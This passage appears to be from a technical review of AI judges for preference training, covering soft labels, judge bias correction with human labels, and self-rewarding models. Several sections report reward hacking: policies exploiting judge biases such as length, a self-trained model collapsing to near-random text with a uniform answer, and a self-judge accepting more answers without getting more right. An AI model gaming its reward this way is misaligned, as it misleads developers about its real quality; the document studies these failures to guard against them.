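Overall accuracy on a random sample can't reveal the difference between Judge E and Judge F, since both score 70%. Checking only the pairs in which the shorter answer is better would reveal it at once, because Judge E is right on about 70% of them and Judge F on none. Such a check requires trusted labels and a guess about which patterns to look for. (The next section discusses how to correct a judge's bias with human labels.)

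## Calibrated judge labels and correction with human labels

If a judge gives a calibrated confidence for each label, developers can give less weight to the labels most likely to be wrong. They can't identify those labels from the judge's overall accuracy alone.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 preference pairs and gets 75% of them right. If its errors are random, the discount from the previous section makes these labels worth at most 2,500 clean ones. Now suppose the judge is 95% confident on half the pairs and 55% confident on the other half, and both figures are correct. Its accuracy is still 75%. But if developers discard the less confident half, each of the remaining 5,000 pairs is worth 0.81 clean pairs, for a total of 4,050. If they instead keep every pair and weight it by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the judge's confidence, the total is 4,100. Using the judge's confidence in either way increases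 the value of the data by more than 60% without correcting any labels, provided that the errors are random and the confidence is accurate.

### One pair under four losses

Let $h$ be the difference inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. It measures how strongly the policy favours the judge's chosen answer over the other. With a hard label, training pushes $h$ up with strength $1-\sigma(h)$, which shrinks as $h$ grows but never reaches zero.

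A soft label replaces "the first answer is better" with the probability $p$ that it is better, such as 0.6. Conservative DPO (cDPO) weights the losses for the two possible labels by $p$ and $1-p$. Geometric DPO (GDPO) multiplies $h$ by $2p-1$ inside the loss, while confidence weighting multiplies the whole loss by $2p-1$. The last three columns of the table give the upward push on $h$ for a pair with $p = 0.6$.

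| Method | Loss | $h = 0$ | $h = 0.41$ | $h = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | $-\log\sigma(h)$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | $-p\log\sigma(h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$ | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| GDPO | $-\log\sigma((2p-1)h)$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Confidence weighting | $-(2p-1)\log\sigma(h)$ | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, when $h$ is zero, all three alternatives cut the push to a fifth. cDPO stops widening the gap at $h = 0.41$, which corresponds to a 60% preference in the Bradley–Terry model, and pushes back if $h$ is larger. The other two keep widening the gap, but gently. At a confidence of 50%, the pair has no effect on them, whereas cDPO pushes the policy to treat the two answers as equal.

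### Measured gains

cDPO did worst in most of the experiments in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, although in theory it makes the best use of calibrated labels because it aims for the correct gap. PaLM 2-L, a large model, labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, averaged over both orders of the pair. They then trained a smaller model and measured how often its answers beat PaLM 2-L's.

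| Task | DPO, hard labels | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful answers | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless answers | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, confidence below 80% only | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

GDPO scored two or three points higher than hard labels on every task. The researchers think cDPO does badly because it fits the probabilities in the data, while a model that writes text needs to put its highest probability on a good answer. In their tests, cDPO was the best of the three at ranking pairs of plans, including pairs from models it hadn't trained on, but it wrote the worst plans.

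PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs, wrote the competing answers and chose the winners, so these gains may partly reflect closer agreement with its preferences. The researchers also had to construct some of the data themselves, because most of PaLM 2-L's labels in the standard preference datasets had a confidence of 95% or more, and at that level a soft label is almost the same as a hard one.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested confidence weighting with very small judges. They trained judges of 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, used them to label the rest, and trained larger models on the result. A separate reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of its earlier version. Across two pairs of models and three datasets, weighting every pair by confidence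 gave an average win rate of 72.3%. Keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs gave 68.5%, and keeping 40% gave 67.5%. The best cut-off differed between datasets, and a strict one left too little data.

Weighting also beat an earlier method that used a small judge's labels without weights, but the comparison is unfair because the earlier method's judges, which were trained differently, matched human labels only about 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the new ones. A cleaner test used the same judge with two weighting formulas. Weights from 0 to 1 gave 72.7%, and weights from 0.5 to 1, which treat doubtful pairs more like certain ones, gave 69.4%. All these figures come from single runs, and the gains tended to shrink as the trained models got larger.

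### Overconfident judges

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from a language model: ask the same question many times and average the verdicts, ask for a numerical score, or read the probabilities of the tokens that stand for each option. These methods can give very different answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared token probabilities with stated ones on 490 pairs. When the token probabilities put answer A's chance of winning above 80%, they averaged 98%, but A won only 61% of the time. When the judge stated a chance above 80%, the average was 88% and A won 76% of the time. Stated probabilities were better but still unreliable, since A won less than half the time where they averaged 69%.

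Poor calibration in judges may come partly from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. Many models used as judges have had both kinds of training.

Overconfidence undermines each of the methods above. If a judge reports 98% confidence on a group of pairs but is right on only 61% of them, cDPO aims for a gap of 3.9 instead of 0.45. Confidence weighting gives each pair a weight of 0.96 instead of 0.22, and GDPO behaves almost like ordinary DPO. A filter that keeps every label above 90% confidence keeps the whole group, including the 39% of labels that are wrong.

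If a judge is overconfident in the same way on every pair, the order of its confidences doesn't change, so keeping the most confident 30% still selects the right pairs. Developers can also correct the confidences by fitting two constants to some human-labelled pairs. The problem is worse if the judge is most confident when it relies on a bias. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 pairs one answer is much longer, and the judge picks the longer one with 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. On the other 700 pairs it is 75% confident and 75% accurate. Keeping the most confident 30% then lowers accuracy from 70.5% to 60%. All 120 wrong labels in the filtered set favour the longer answer, so training on it would teach a model to write longer answers.

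### Reliability signals that didn't help

Developers might instead weight comparisons by outside signs of reliability, such as the rater's fluency in English or the number of people who reviewed the pair. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) tested more than ten such signals on six datasets of subjective preferences, each with between 3,300 and 98,000 comparisons. Li measured log-loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability predicted for the actual outcome. A prediction of 50% gives a log-loss of 0.69. On four datasets, the best signal changed the log-loss by 0.0002 or less, and statistical tests ruled out an effect as large as 0.005. On the other two, the original Chatbot Arena data and UltraFeedback, the best signal made predictions worse.

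Li tested how well weighted data predict preferences but didn't train a policy, and the signals came from outside the judge. The results therefore don't contradict the gains from using a judge's own confidence, but they do suggest that information about who labelled a pair or when won't help developers much.

Li's main experiment combined the votes of many judges on four benchmarks with known answers. After calibration, keeping every judge gave a lower log-loss than keeping the five most accurate, for example 0.016 against 0.019 on JudgeBench. Even a judge that is usually wrong can help, because the method learns to reverse its votes. But these losses look too low. A wrong prediction has a log-loss of at least 0.69, so with an average loss of 0.016, at most about 2% of pairs can be wrong. Before calibration, the full panel was wrong on 26%. Rescaling a single score can't normally correct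 so many errors, unless the correct label was nearly always the same, for instance because the better answer usually came first. In that case the comparison would be weak evidence about which judges to keep.

### The limit that bias sets

Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer the more formal of two answers, and the true rate is close to one half. An estimate from $n$ human labels has a variance of about $0.25/n$. Unlimited judge labels would remove this sampling error. But if the judge picks the formal answer more often than people do, by an amount $b$, a squared error of $b^2$ remains. The two errors are equal when

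$$\frac{0.25}{n} = b^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{0.25}{b^2}$$

| Judge's bias $b$ | Human labels that unlimited judge labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 625 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 |

With a bias $b$ of 0.05, the first thousand judge labels are worth 91 human labels, and a million more add the equivalent of only nine. An accurate judge can still be this biased. One that is right on 95% of pairs has a $b$ of 0.05 if every error favours formal answers, and zero if the errors favour each side equally.

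Calibration doesn't rule out bias either. It only requires the errors at each level of confidence to average zero, as Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. Suppose a judge is 70% confident on every pair and favours the longer answer in half of them. People agree with it 65% of the time when it favours the longer answer and 75% of the time when it favours the shorter one. The judge is perfectly calibrated because people agree with it 70% of the time overall, but on every pair it overestimates the chance that people prefer the longer answer by five percentage points.

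Adding more judges doesn't solve this if they share the bias. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove that in a simple model, where all the judges respond to both quality and some irrelevant feature, you can't tell from their scores which is which. Swapping the two leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged, however many answers the judges score. They therefore rewrite answers to change their format or length while keeping the content, and measure how the scores change. They then combine the judges to reduce the effect of those changes. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, this raised the panel's accuracy to 64.6%, from 59.6% with the best existing method, though on one of the 12 datasets it did slightly worse than an existing method. The method can correct only for features that someone thought to vary, and it relies on the rewrites leaving quality unchanged.

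### How far human labels can correct a judge

Researchers can estimate a judge's bias from a small set of human labels. Suppose the judge prefers the longer answer in 60% of a million pairs. People label 1,000 similar pairs, and on these the judge prefers the longer answer 61% of the time, while people prefer it 52% of the time. The estimated bias is 9 points, so the corrected rate for the million pairs is 51%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and survey researchers have used similar methods for decades.

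The correction removes the bias on average but adds noise. If the judge and people disagree on a share $d$ of pairs, the variance of the correction is about $d/n$, compared with $0.25/n$ for an estimate from human labels alone. Above 25% disagreement, the corrected estimate is therefore less precise than the human-only estimate. Developers can avoid that loss by giving the judge's labels less weight. The best weight, $1-2d$, reduces the variance to $d(1-d)/n$. The table shows how many human labels alone would match the precision of 1,000 human labels combined with judge labels at this weight, assuming unlimited judge labels and an even split of preferences.

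| Disagreement | Full correction | Best weight on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,500 | 2,780 |
| 20% | 1,250 | 1,560 |
| 30% | 830 | 1,190 |
| 37% | 680 | 1,070 |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the human labels needed by more than half. Suppose the model gets 10% of questions wrong and the judge's verdicts are also wrong 10% of the time. The most useful such judge flags every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. With this judge, 1,000 human labels are as useful as 1,800 without it. As both error rates approach zero, the second figure approaches 2,000, which is the theorem's limit. In the paper's experiments, the savings were smaller than the theorem allows.

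This theorem matters most for the newest models, because a stronger judge may not exist. But it is about measuring a model's accuracy and doesn't directly limit training, where a judge may be better at comparing two answers than the policy is at writing them.

### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction to the DPO loss in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Their method starts with $N$ judge-labelled pairs and a smaller set of $n$ human-labelled pairs.

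1. The judge labels the human-labelled pairs too, so each of these has both labels.
2. Each of these pairs gets a weight $w$, because its answers may come from a different source. The weight is the probability that the source of the judge-labelled pairs would write both answers, divided by the same probability for the source of the human-labelled pairs. If these probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate the ratio.
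3. The method computes the ordinary DPO loss on the judge-labelled pairs, then subtracts the estimated effect of the judge's bias:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge pairs}} \ell(\text{judge label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(\text{judge label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

4. Training adjusts the policy to reduce this corrected loss.

With correct weights, the two terms that contain judge labels cancel on average, leaving the loss that human labels would have given. Where the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero. Where they disagree, it equals $-h$, with $h$ measured in favour of the judge's choice, so subtracting it adds $wh$ to the sum. Each disagreement then pushes the policy towards the human's choice with constant force. Unlike the push in ordinary DPO, this one doesn't fade as the policy comes to agree with the human, so a flexible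 policy could keep lowering the loss by driving $h$ to extreme values on a few pairs. Xia and colleagues prove a guarantee that rules this out by assuming bounded rewards. Under that guarantee, halving the disagreement between judge and people reduces the error from the human sample as much as doubling the number of human labels.

They tested the method on three tasks and planted a bias in the judge for each. In the main experiments, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels. A sentiment classifier supplied these for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue, so the experiments used no new human labels. The table compares debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the mixture of trusted and judge labels, and with DPO on trusted labels for every pair. The figures are win rates according to the model that supplied the trusted labels.

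| Task | Planted bias | Judge's agreement with trusted labels | Mixed labels | Debiased | All trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | First answer | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Longer answer | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Answer the judge itself would be likelier to write | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

Debiasing closed a little over half of the gap for film reviews, and about a third or less for the other two tasks. The debiased summaries also had a higher win rate, 74.1% against 71.9%, when the judge was a GPT model not used in training. For dialogue, the same judge gave win rates of 55.4% and 53.8%, a difference within the margin of error. With Haiku as the judge, correcting for different answer sources added only 0.6 points on summaries, also within the margin of error. Each result comes from a single trained policy.

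The main comparisons don't include training on the trusted 20% alone, without the judge's labels. With 37% disagreement, the earlier calculation suggests that judge labels can add only about 7% to the value of the trusted ones, and that a full correction may do more harm than good. That calculation concerns a single preference rate, though, and a policy has far more to learn. Without the trusted-only baseline, the results show that debiasing beats naive mixing, but not that the judge's labels were worth including.

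### Choosing which pairs people label

Human labels correct the judge only where the two disagree, so they are most useful on pairs where disagreement is likely. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 5% of easy pairs, which make up nine tenths of the data, and on 45% of the remaining hard pairs. Random sampling would spend a tenth of the human labels on hard pairs. The most efficient split spends a quarter on them and reaches the same precision with about 20% fewer labels, provided the estimate still weights hard pairs as a tenth of the data.

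A judge's confidence, if calibrated, can identify the hard pairs. If the judge is overconfident, choosing pairs by low confidence would tend to miss its worst mistakes, so some human labels should always go to pairs on which it seems certain. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study the related question of how to divide a fixed budget for human annotation between ground-truth labels and preferences between AI outputs. They prove that their method makes the best possible use of the budget as the amount of data grows.

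Du and colleagues choose which pairs to send to the judge, and use a separate sample of human labels to help correct it. When the better answer in a pair is also the longer one, it is unclear whether the judge chose it for quality or length. Their method therefore favours pairs in which the better answer isn't the longer one, and gives priority to those that would most affect the policy. They tested it on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, using 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The estimated gap between the resulting policy and the ideal one was 29% smaller than with a method that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs. But accuracy in predicting people's choices was almost the same, at 58.27% for their method, 58.21% for the one that ignored bias and 58.22% for random selection. Their method also has to learn the form of the judge's bias from earlier human labels,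 and in simulations with too few of these, it did worse than the method that ignored bias.

### Why a correction expires

A correction is based on the judge's average error on one set of answers. Suppose 1% of the original pairs contain an answer with invented citations, which the judge prefers 90% of the time and people prefer 20% of the time. The judge is unbiased on the other pairs. It overrates the answers with invented citations by 70 percentage points, but its bias over the whole dataset is only 0.7 points, so a correction fitted to that dataset subtracts 0.7. If training raises the share of such pairs to half, the bias becomes 35 points, but the old correction still subtracts 0.7.

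Du and colleagues give the general rule that the new bias equals the old bias plus the sum, over all kinds of pair, of the judge's error on each kind times the change in how common that kind is. Training against a judge makes overrated answers more common, so these changes tend to add up. Wang calibrated the judges before training, but the policies still exploited them.

Reweighting the old human labels helps only while the labelled pairs still cover what the policy writes. If invented citations appear in 10 of 1,000 human-labelled pairs but in half of the pairs the policy now produces, each of the 10 needs a weight of 50. The estimate depends so heavily on those 10 that the 1,000 labels are only as informative as about 40 new ones. If none of the original pairs contain invented citations, no reweighting can correct for them.

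Xia and colleagues ran into this problem in a second version of their method, which samples new answers during training and recalculates the weights as the policy changes. They limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, so an answer that has become 50 times as common gets only 25% more weight. A wider range lowered win rates. On summaries, this version raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as the judge, but the win rate did not improve with the independent GPT judge.

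The more reliable remedy is to collect new human labels on the current policy's answers and refit the correction. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) describes a calibration step for agents that refits the judge's confidence on the ten most recent comparisons. With only ten labels, an estimated rate near one half has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 100 labels, and developers need a new set each time the policy's answers change substantially.

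## Models that judge their own answers

When a model judges its own answers, each training update changes the judge as well as the policy, whereas a separate judge stays fixed. This could help if learning to write better answers also makes the model better at grading them. But it could entrench errors, because a model that makes a mistake may not recognise it when grading.

### The first self-rewarding models

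In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on its own judgements. They started from human data, with 3,200 written answers and 1,630 examples of grading whose scores agreed with people's rankings. Each later round of training had four steps.

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts, and the model in training samples four answers to each.
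2. The model in training grades each answer three times, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The system averages the three grades.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs. The new model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the model's answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's. Judging accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as human raters.

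| Stage | Win rate | Judging accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| One self-judged round | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Two self-judged rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Most of the judging ability came from the human rankings, since accuracy was only 65.1% without the grading examples. The self-judged rounds added three points, some of which may be due to chance because the test set had only 541 examples.

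The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and many judges favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer, and preferred the later models, though length could have affected their choices too. Gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning, which the researchers took as a sign that the training mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

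A different model, Claude 2, compared checkpoints to decide when each training run should stop, so the process didn't rely entirely on the model's own judgments. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether the model could exploit its own grading.

### Training the judge, and checking it against itself

Yuan's rounds train the model only on answers, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. Meta-Rewarding, a later method by Wu and colleagues, trains the judging directly. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the same model also acts as a meta-judge, which compares judgements of an answer and picks the better one. DPO then trains the model on these choices. The resulting judge agreed with GPT-4 and with people more often than a judge produced by plain self-rewarding, though improvement slowed in later rounds. Process-based Self-Rewarding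 applies the idea to individual steps of a mathematical solution. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that many of these methods still depend on people for the initial training, the prompts or the format of the judgements.

Another group of methods checks whether a model's judgements contradict each other. A model trained with DPO can judge answers in two ways, by being prompted to grade them or through its implied reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with Yuan's recipe. The two judges disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as if both had guessed at random. On a standard test of judges, the prompted judge was right only about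 half the time, so its labels may have been close to random from the start.

Their remedy penalises disagreement between the two judges and trains only on pairs where they agree. A related method tries to keep the implied rewards consistent from one round to the next. Agreement between judges inside one model is weak evidence of correctness, because both can have the same fault. In this case, though, the labels on which the judges agreed were more accurate than those of either judge alone.

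### The generation–verification gap

Self-judging can improve a model only if its judgements separate its better answers from its worse ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average true quality of model $f$'s answers, and $J(f[w])$ is the average after the model's own judgements have been used to filter or reweight them.

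Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem, and 40 are right. When it grades them, it accepts all 40 right answers and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% among all the answers to 57% among the 70 accepted, a gap of 17 percentage points.

If fine-tuning reproduces the filtered answers exactly, the next 100 answers contain 57 right ones and 43 wrong ones, and the model accepts them all. The filter removes nothing and the gap is zero, although the model is still wrong 43% of the time. If the judge's false-positive rate had stayed at 50%, the second round would have reached 73% accuracy.

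Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. On mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap. Larger models had one, and with some judging methods, its share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training.

The kind of task mattered as much as the size of the model. On factual questions, a 72-billion-parameter model answered correctly 41% of the time, and filtering added less than a third of a point. Recalling a fact and checking it draw on the same knowledge. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9%, but filtering added 17 points. Smaller models gained nothing on Sudoku, even though a completed grid is easy to check in principle, so the benefit depends on whether the particular model can do the checking.

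When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the first round's gain came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

### Sharpening

Self-judging can improve a model even though it adds no outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-judging makes the model's existing knowledge easier to reach. In this process, which they call sharpening, training concentrates the model's probability on the answers it already rates highly. The rating can come from a prompted judgement, but their theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

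A model can miss its most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it gives the first token A a probability of 60% and B 40%. A leads to three different answers, each with an overall probability of 20%, while B leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%. Always choosing the most probable next token produces one of the 20% answers, although the answer that starts with B is twice as probable. Finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, so the model can recognise an answer that it would have trouble finding.

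With log-probability as the reward, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose every prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%. The most probable answer is right on 60% of prompts, and the second most probable is right on the other 40%.

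| Rounds | Accuracy where the top answer is right | Accuracy where the second answer is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| 1 | 55% | 34% | 47% |
| 2 | 71% | 26% | 53% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | 58% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Overall accuracy rises quickly, then approaches 60%, the share of prompts on which the model's top answer was right from the start. On the other prompts, the model gets steadily worse and becomes as confident as it is on the prompts it gets right.

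Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their repeated rounds. A single answer became more likely to be right, but a set of many answers became less likely to include a right one. They suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

Whether sharpening helps in practice depends on how often a model's most probable answers are its best ones. Huang and colleagues found fairly encouraging evidence when they tested seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat taking the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers kept some of the benefit. The theory also requires coverage, meaning the original model must already produce good answers often enough for sampling to find them. Reinforcement learning can in theory do without coverage, but only if it deliberately explores unlikely answers.

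### What the convergence theorem proves

Fu's theorem would, if taken at its authors' word, explain why repeated self-rewarding succeeds even from a poor start. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, also use the model's log-probability as the reward, so their analysis covers sharpening and not the prompted grading in Yuan's experiment. They define failure on a prompt as giving the model's own most probable answer, $y_T^*$, a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the failure rate obeys

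$$\text{failure rate} \;\lesssim\; \frac{S + I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The term $S$ doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but $I_T$ shrinks with each round. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its top two answers. The condition number $\kappa_0$ is the average reciprocal of the probability of the initial model's top answer, so it is large when that model is unsure.

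The formula does not take into account whether an answer is correct. In the example above, the prompts on which the model converges to a wrong answer count as successes, as would a model that gave the same answer to every prompt with complete certainty. The theorem therefore proves that the model becomes more confident and consistent, which raises accuracy only where the favoured answer is right.

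Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't fit an external preference. But they describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem doesn't support that description, since training amplifies a bias on 40% of the prompts in the example.

The claim about overcoming a poor start is also weaker than it looks. The number of rounds affects only $I_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$. Because $c$ covers the initial model as well as the later ones, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so $I_T$ can't exceed $S$. Adding rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, and the remaining term, $S$, still depends on how unsure the initial model was.

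The bound may be uninformative for long answers. If a model's top answer has 200 tokens with a probability of 90% each, the whole answer has a probability of about seven in ten billion, and $S$ is at least 38,000. With 10,000 pairs per round, and without the omitted factors, the formula limits a probability to some number above 380, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

### Gains followed by collapse

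Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with consistency as the reward. The model generated 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if its final result matched the most common result among them. The model had no access to the correct answers.

At first this worked well. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on unseen competition problems as one trained with the correct answers, and its accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At 16 problems per step, the model had not yet gone through the whole set once when accuracy peaked. A model trained with the correct answers kept improving past that point.

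As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence both jumped. The model had started to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem. This policy is optimal under the reward, because every answer earns 1 when they all agree. Training for more than two passes over one of the easier sets produced a similar collapse.

Two further runs help to explain the collapse. In one, the original model supplied all the majority answers before training began. Training stayed stable and reached comparable accuracy, so constantly updating the labels had brought little benefit and had made the collapse possible. In the other, Shafayat and colleagues trained on only 30 problems. The model's attempts at nearly every problem again converged on a single answer, but accuracy stayed high. The researchers suspect that the model reached agreement on all 30 problems before it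 learned to give the same answer to every problem, and that training then had nothing left to reinforce because every attempt received the same reward.

### More convincing but no more correct

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a failure that looks like progress, which makes it harder to spot than a model that gives the same result to every problem. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, then judged its own answers without the answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

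During self-training, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. The model's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, and its Youden index fell from 0.31 to 0.06. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

Training with the answer key as the reward added just three points of accuracy, so the judge wasn't the only reason accuracy stayed flat. Suppressing the model's reasoning also mattered. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% correct, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training. Acceptance can never exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so the gap must be small for a model that is usually right. The rise in acceptance is also less consistent than the headline result suggests. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy,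 acceptance rose significantly in three runs and not at all in two others. Still, the danger is greatest on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which are the ones developers most want it to improve on.

Moral arguments have no answer key, so a failure there is harder to detect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model at Google DeepMind to argue about dilemmas from novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

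After training, the model judged ambiguous moral choices more consistently. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But when the user told a story from either side of a conflict, the model sided with the user about as often as before (44.0%, previously 45.3%). It also accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The reward had favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured.

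Training made the same model write more decisively, but as a judge it reached a verdict less often. On pairs of arguments that people had rated, the share it left undecided rose from 34% to 47%. When it did reach a verdict, it was as accurate as before.

### Where repeated filtering ends up

The filtering threshold of Feng and colleagues concerns a single round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse what happens when developers generate data, filter it and retrain many times with the same filter. Their theory is for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of parameters $\theta$. The filter has its own parameters, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what they predict. Let $D_k$ be the average squared distance between the model's estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. Then

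$$D_k \;\le\; \rho^{2k} D_0 + p\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}} + \frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}} + \dots + \frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is less than 1. The first term is the initial distance from the filter's parameters, which shrinks every round. The second is sampling noise, which depends on the number of parameters $p$, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the amount of data kept per round, $n_j$. It vanishes if that amount keeps growing. The model then converges to the filter's parameters, whether or not these are right.

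Suppose the true value is 10, the filter is centred on 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 13 moves to 12, 11.5 and 11.25, so its error falls from 3 and levels off at 1. A model that starts at 9.5 moves to 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round, then grows towards 1, twice what it was at the start. With a stricter filter, both models would approach 11 in fewer rounds.

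Yi and colleagues found matching patterns in practice. They retrained an image generator for 40 rounds, starting from 500 handwritten digits. With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved rapidly and then levelled off. Weaker filters led to an earlier plateau or a decline. A small language model that summarised news also improved and then levelled off over 15 rounds, but its filter scored the summaries against human-written references.

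All these filters used outside information and stayed fixed, whereas a self-judging model's filter changes with the model. In the regression setting, a filter centred on the model's current estimate would discard deviations equally on both sides, so the average would not move and further rounds would add only noise. A self-judging model can improve only if it judges by a better standard than its answers already reflect, that is, if it has a generation–verification gap. If developers freeze an early version as the judge, the theorem suggests that repeated rounds will move the model towards that version's judgements, including its mistakes.

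### How many rounds still help

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds from a weaker and a stronger starting model. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length.

| Labels from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own grading, weaker start | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| The model's own grading, stronger start | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
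| Two internal judges that agree, weaker start | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |
| Two internal judges that agree, stronger start | 22.1% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
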